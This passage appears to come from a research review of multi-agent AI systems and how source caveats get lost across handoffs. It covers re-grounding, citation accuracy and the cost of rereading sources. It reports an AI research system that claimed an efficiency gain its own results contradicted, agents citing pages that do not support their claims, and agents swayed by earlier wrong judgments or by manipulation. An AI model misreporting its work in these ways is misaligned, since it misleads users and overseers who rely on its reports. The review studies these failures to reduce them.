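To test the idea, the researchers returned to the small model that answered questions with web search. They gave its answer to a second component, either alone or with a confidence score, a written description of the uncertainty, or a signal from the activations. The second component detected the model's uncertainty best with the signal from the activations. Classifiers that used the model's later layers did better than those that used earlier ones.

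This shows that the activations contain usable information about doubt, but it is limited evidence that agents should exchange it. The researchers defined uncertainty as the variation among 20 sampled answers. A system that can draw 20 samples could calculate this variation and send it as a number, so on this test the latent signal's main advantage is that it avoids the sampling. The test also measured how well a component could detect uncertainty, but not whether it chose a better response, and better responses were the reason for preferring a richer signal.

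In practice, many commercial models return text without giving customers access to their activations. Different models also represent information differently, so a chain like Cao and Dou's, with five models from five developers, would need some form of translation at every handoff.

The most serious objection is that people can't read the signal. After the Columbia accident, investigators could compare slides, spoken summaries and minutes to find where a warning had disappeared. If the warning had been a vector, they would have needed a separate tool to interpret it and a reason to trust that tool. A doctor using an agent's treatment plan has the same difficulty, because the text may read "drug X reduces relapse" while the doubt is in numbers that only the next model receives.

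The paper acknowledges this and recommends adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the system. But if a model writes the summary, the summary may not match the vectors' effect on the receiver, and a reviewer who reads only the summary could not tell. A latent signal is easiest to justify when it passes between copies of one open model and supplements a record that gives the source in plain words.

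## Going back to the original source

An agent that receives a claim, even with a confidence score or a record of its evidence, still depends on an earlier agent's reading of the source. **Re-grounding** means having a later agent consult the original source instead of relying only on that agent's summary. It has weaker and stronger forms, depending on how much of the source reaches the later agent:

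1. **A citation in the summary** names the source, as in "Drug X reduces relapse (2026 preprint)." The receiver knows where to look, but has only the sender's version of the finding.
2. **A verbatim quotation** gives the source's own words, such as "drug X may reduce relapse". This keeps the hedge, but the sender chooses where the quotation starts and stops, so the 40 patients may still be missing.
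3. **A pointer to a stored document** leads to a saved copy of what the first agent read. Every caveat is available, even if the web page has since changed, but only to an agent that opens the copy.
4. **An independent reading** happens when a later agent opens the document and decides for itself what it supports before anyone uses the claim.

Strictly speaking, only an independent reading reconnects the claim to the original source, while the other forms make such a reading easier. In practice, a quotation protects the claim better than a pointer if the receiver reads the quotation but would ignore the pointer. Ordinary software can also verify a quotation easily by searching the stored copy for the exact words.

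### Five hops or one reading

Suppose that a caveat has a probability of 0.8 of surviving each time an agent reads a text and writes about it. After five hops, the probability that it is still there is

$$0.8^5\approx0.33$$

If every agent reads the source instead, the fifth agent's text has the caveat with a probability of 0.8, whatever the other four wrote. This comparison rests on four assumptions:

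- A caveat is equally likely to survive a reading of a short note and a reading of the source.
- Losses at different hops are independent.
- No agent restores a lost caveat by guessing.
- An agent that reads the source relies on what it finds there, even if an earlier summary differs.

The first assumption is unrealistic, since a 60-page trial report is harder to read than a 100-word note. But this difficulty affects both methods, because the chain also starts with an agent reading the report. If a caveat survives a reading of the source with probability $q$ and a reading of a note with probability $p$, the five-hop chain keeps it with probability $qp^4$ and a direct reading keeps it with probability $q$. A direct reading is therefore $1/p^4$ times as likely to keep the caveat, however hard the source is to read. This factor is about 2.4 when $p$ is 0.8, but only 1.08 when $p$ is 0.98.

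Re-grounding therefore helps most when much of the damage happens in later handoffs. In Cao and Dou's text-only chains with a single model, about two-thirds of the damage happened in the first rewrite. A later agent that made the same mistakes as the first would gain less from going back to the source than the 0.8 example suggests.

### What rereading costs

The table describes an example report with 50 claims, each with one caveat and each based on its own 10,000-token document. The report passes through five agents, and a decision depends on five of the claims. The table uses the same survival probability of 0.8 and leaves out the comparatively small number of tokens in the summaries.

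| Arrangement | Source tokens read | Caveats kept on the 5 decisive claims | Caveats kept on all 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first agent reads the sources | 500,000 | 1.6 | 16 |
| The last agent also rereads the 5 decisive sources | 550,000 | 4 | 19 |
| The last agent also rereads all 50 sources | 1,000,000 | 4 | 40 |
| All five agents read all 50 sources | 2,500,000 | 4 | 40 |

Selective rereading adds 10% to the cost and protects the decision as well as rereading everything does. Having all five agents read every source costs far more and doesn't improve the final text, though it would help if the middle agents also had to act on the claims.

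The extra 10% is small compared with what such systems already use. In Anthropic's data from 2025, agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and systems with several agents used about 15 times as many. Anthropic concluded that systems with several agents are worth their cost only for valuable tasks.

The harder problem is choosing which claims to check. An agent should check the claims that would change the decision if they were false, rather than the ones that sound most doubtful, because a claim that has lost its hedge sounds safe. If a treatment plan includes drug X only because of the claim that it reduces relapse, someone should open the preprint.

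More generally, rereading is worthwhile if

$$rL>c$$

where $r$ is the chance that it prevents a wrong decision, $L$ is the harm that decision would cause and $c$ is the cost of rereading. If $L$ is a patient receiving a useless drug, even a small $r$ justifies opening one document.

### Summaries written from the full record

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* reports the closest experiment to this comparison. Chains of agents passed on 300-character notes about artificial worlds. In one variant, each agent still played from a 300-character note but could also read the complete record of all earlier lives when writing the next note. In the worlds where the ordinary chains had lost the most, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. Notes by one model, gpt-6.1-sol, contained 47% of the facts about a world, compared with 24% in the ordinary chain.

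Most of the loss therefore came from summarizing summaries, and less from the length limit. Agents that received the complete record instead of a note did as well as a single agent that had played all the lives, so changing agents did no harm in itself. Many systems update the previous summary when they compact a long history. The paper recommends writing each summary of unfinished work from the record instead.

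The experiment favored rereading in some ways. The record was accurate, and each life lasted at most 60 moves, so the writer had much less to read than many research agents do. The agents also had to work out hidden rules, which is different from preserving a caveat that a source states outright.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern when models had to correct a mistaken conclusion using their memory. When the memory kept the information behind the conclusion, the strongest model, Claude Opus, recovered the right answer every time. In the comparison where the memory had dropped that information, every model scored zero, including Opus.

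### What two developers recommend

In a June 2025 account of its research system, Anthropic recommends that subagents save some kinds of output in external storage and give the lead agent only a reference. The aim is to prevent a "game of telephone" and avoid copying long texts through the conversation. Anthropic finds this especially useful for structured outputs such as code, reports and charts.

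The reference points to a stored document that the subagent wrote. If the subagent's report on drug X omits the 40 patients, an agent that opens the report will not find them. The reference lets an agent read the report itself instead of the lead agent's paraphrase, but to check the subagent's reading of the preprint, the agent also needs a link to the preprint.

The separate citation agent works with the source documents, but it starts after the research has finished. Its task is to find the right places for citations, not to correct claims that go further than their sources.

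Cognition, which develops the coding agent Devin, initially argued for sharing much more. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) advised developers to share an agent's full trace (everything it has seen and done), not just individual messages. In Yan's example, two subagents build parts of a copy of the game *Flappy Bird*. One makes a background that looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, the other makes a bird that moves wrongly, and a third agent has to combine them. Giving both subagents the original request may not prevent these mistakes, because earlier conversation and tool results can affect what the request means.

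Yan recommended using a single agent with one continuous context by default. For tasks too long for that, Yan suggested having another model compress the history into key details and decisions, but warned that this is hard to get right. Sharing everything therefore avoids the need for a summary only until a task outgrows the context.

In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way. When one agent reviewed another's code, the review worked best if the two had shared no context beforehand. The reviewer saw the code changes and looked up anything else it needed. It found an average of two bugs in each set of Devin's changes, and about 58% of the bugs were severe.

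Yan suggests that a reviewer without the author's context has to work out what the code does and can question instructions that the author accepted. The reviewer's context window is also less crowded. The author then decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on, based on what it knows the user wanted.

The two pieces of advice are compatible if a reviewer needs the original material but is better off without the author's interpretation. In a research system, this would mean giving the reviewer the preprint before the summary. The evidence is limited, though, because Cognition is describing its own product and Yan gives no figures for reviewers that did share context.

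### Evidence inside the report

A subagent can also include parts of the source in its report, so the orchestrator doesn't have to open the source itself. In the GAIA2 tests of *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, success fell most when the subagents' reports lacked evidence, meaning important tool outputs such as search results. Including these outputs is closer to quoting the source than to rereading it.

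In one case from the related GAIA benchmark, a subagent had to find Greenland's estimated population for 2020, as Wikipedia gave it on January 1, 2021. It reported that it had found only later figures and asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and instructions for retrieving the old version, which contained the figure 56,081. If the subagent had sent only the most recent number, the orchestrator might have accepted it.

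The researchers explain that an orchestrator cannot judge how reliable a report is without the evidence. This is plausible, but each result in the comparison averages only two runs, and GAIA2 measures whether agents complete tasks in a changing environment, not whether they preserve caveats.

Communication between the orchestrator and its subagents, including this evidence, made up about 9% of the system's cost on GAIA2 and an estimated 35% on GAIA. The system still cost less in total than the two others in the comparison, partly because it could change a subagent's tools or task before the subagent wasted more work.

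### Checking individual claims

Even when a report cites all its sources, a reader may need hours to find out which passage supports which sentence. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, call for **claim-level auditability** in deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. An independent reviewer should be able to check a claim with far less effort than it took to produce, using only the report, its sources and a graph that links the two. The researchers propose four measures:

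| Measure | What it counts | What it could miss in the drug example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | The share of claims with a complete path back to a source | The path can lead to the preprint even if the claim has lost its "may" |
| Provenance soundness | The share of citations whose source entails the claim, according to a chosen cut-off | A lenient cut-off would accept "reduces" for "may reduce" |
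| Contradiction transparency | The share of conflicts between the retrieved sources that the report mentions | A failed replication doesn't count if the agent never found it |
| Audit effort | The average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim | A quick check can still miss a caveat |

The paper illustrates these measures with an invented report that makes three claims based on four sources. Adding a graph raises coverage from 0.33 to 1, soundness from 0.25 to 1 and contradiction transparency from 0 to 1. The researchers did not test whether a real system would improve as much.

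They also give an example of why audit effort matters. The AI Scientist, an automated research system developed by Sakana, reported that it had made a model's training more efficient, but its own results showed 23% more computation and 18% more running time. Independent evaluators had to spend hours reconstructing what had happened from the code and logs, because the logs recorded what the system ran but not why it interpreted the results as support for its claim.

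A log showing that an agent opened the preprint has the same weakness. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evidence that supports a conclusion from the steps that influenced it. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without supporting it. The researchers reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do, and none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the complete path from evidence to result.

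### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation may make readers trust a sentence more, even if the cited page doesn't support it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated reports by 14 models and found that their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures for every provider. When the models searched more, accuracy fell while the other two measures stayed about as high.

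Estimates of how often citations support their claims vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025), which used data from August 2025, reports citation accuracy between 40% and 68% for three AI search engines and about 40% for Gemini's deep research mode. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark, in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The systems and questions differed, and newer models may do better, so none of these figures is a general accuracy rate.

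That paper also distinguishes citations of sources that don't exist from citations of real sources that don't support the claim. Software can detect many nonexistent sources by testing whether a link works, but checking whether a real source supports the claim requires reading it. This is why a citation is the weakest form of re-grounding.

Handoffs create further opportunities for error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a system whose writer receives a plan, one-page notes from several researcher agents, and a list of web addresses the agents have verified. Each researcher numbers its own references, so "source 3" can mean a different document in each note. A writer that combines two notes could easily attach a correct claim to the wrong document. It might also base a sentence on the title of a listed source, which seldom has room for caveats.

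### Sources that are wrong or hard to read

Rereading a source can show whether a claim matches it, but not whether the source is right. If the first agent used a press release, a later agent that carefully reads the same release will confirm any exaggeration in it. The later agent therefore needs to find the paper that the release describes. In Greenberg's citation network, a reader would have had to go past the influential reviews to the experiments.

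Even the original paper may be unreliable. Rasheed and colleagues note that Google Scholar includes fabricated papers, and that investigations at Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, led to more than 11,300 retractions by 2024. An agent can also choose poor sources when better ones are available. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of its research system tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers, and guidance on source quality helped correct this. To find out whether drug X works, an agent has to look for other studies as well as reread the preprint.

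When a document is long, a second reader may miss the same caveat as the first, especially if both are copies of one model. Using a different model may help. So may replacing a general question like "Is this summary accurate?" with specific ones like "How many patients were there, and has anyone replicated the result?", so that the reader knows what to look for.

Searching a long document for the relevant passage takes less work than reading all of it, but the search can fail. Some of the dialogues in *Reclaim Evaluation* gave the figures needed for a calculation only once, then repeated the wrong total many times. Searching for the original figures led to a score of only 0.09, where 1 would be full recovery. A pointer is therefore more useful if it leads to the exact passage, with enough surrounding text to include conditions and limits.

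### Reviewers influenced by the summary

An agent that has already seen a summary may read the source differently. Gong and colleagues found that a wrong message could override answers that models got right from the evidence alone. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) found that after receiving an earlier agent's judgment, agents with the full evidence returned only partly to their own reading. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that a judge with access to the source still accepted unsupported inferences.

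Such influence violates the assumption that an agent relies on what it finds in the source. If the fifth agent in the earlier example uses its own reading only half the time and otherwise repeats the summary, the caveat survives with a probability of about

$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.33\approx0.56$$

instead of 0.8. Rasheed and colleagues point out a related weakness in automated review. The reviewer often works from the same collected evidence as the writer, so it can check whether the report is consistent but may not notice that an earlier agent misread a source or answered the wrong question.

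Reading the source before the summary may not be enough. In Gong and colleagues' tests, models that had answered first could still adopt the wrong answer afterward. It may be safer to save an agent's first answer and not let that agent revise it. One agent could read the preprint and write "may reduce relapse, 40 patients, not replicated" without seeing the summary. Another agent, or a person, would then compare this with the summary's "reduces relapse" and return to the relevant passage if the two differ. The comparing agent could still favor the more confident version, so the system should keep the cautious wording until someone has checked the passage.
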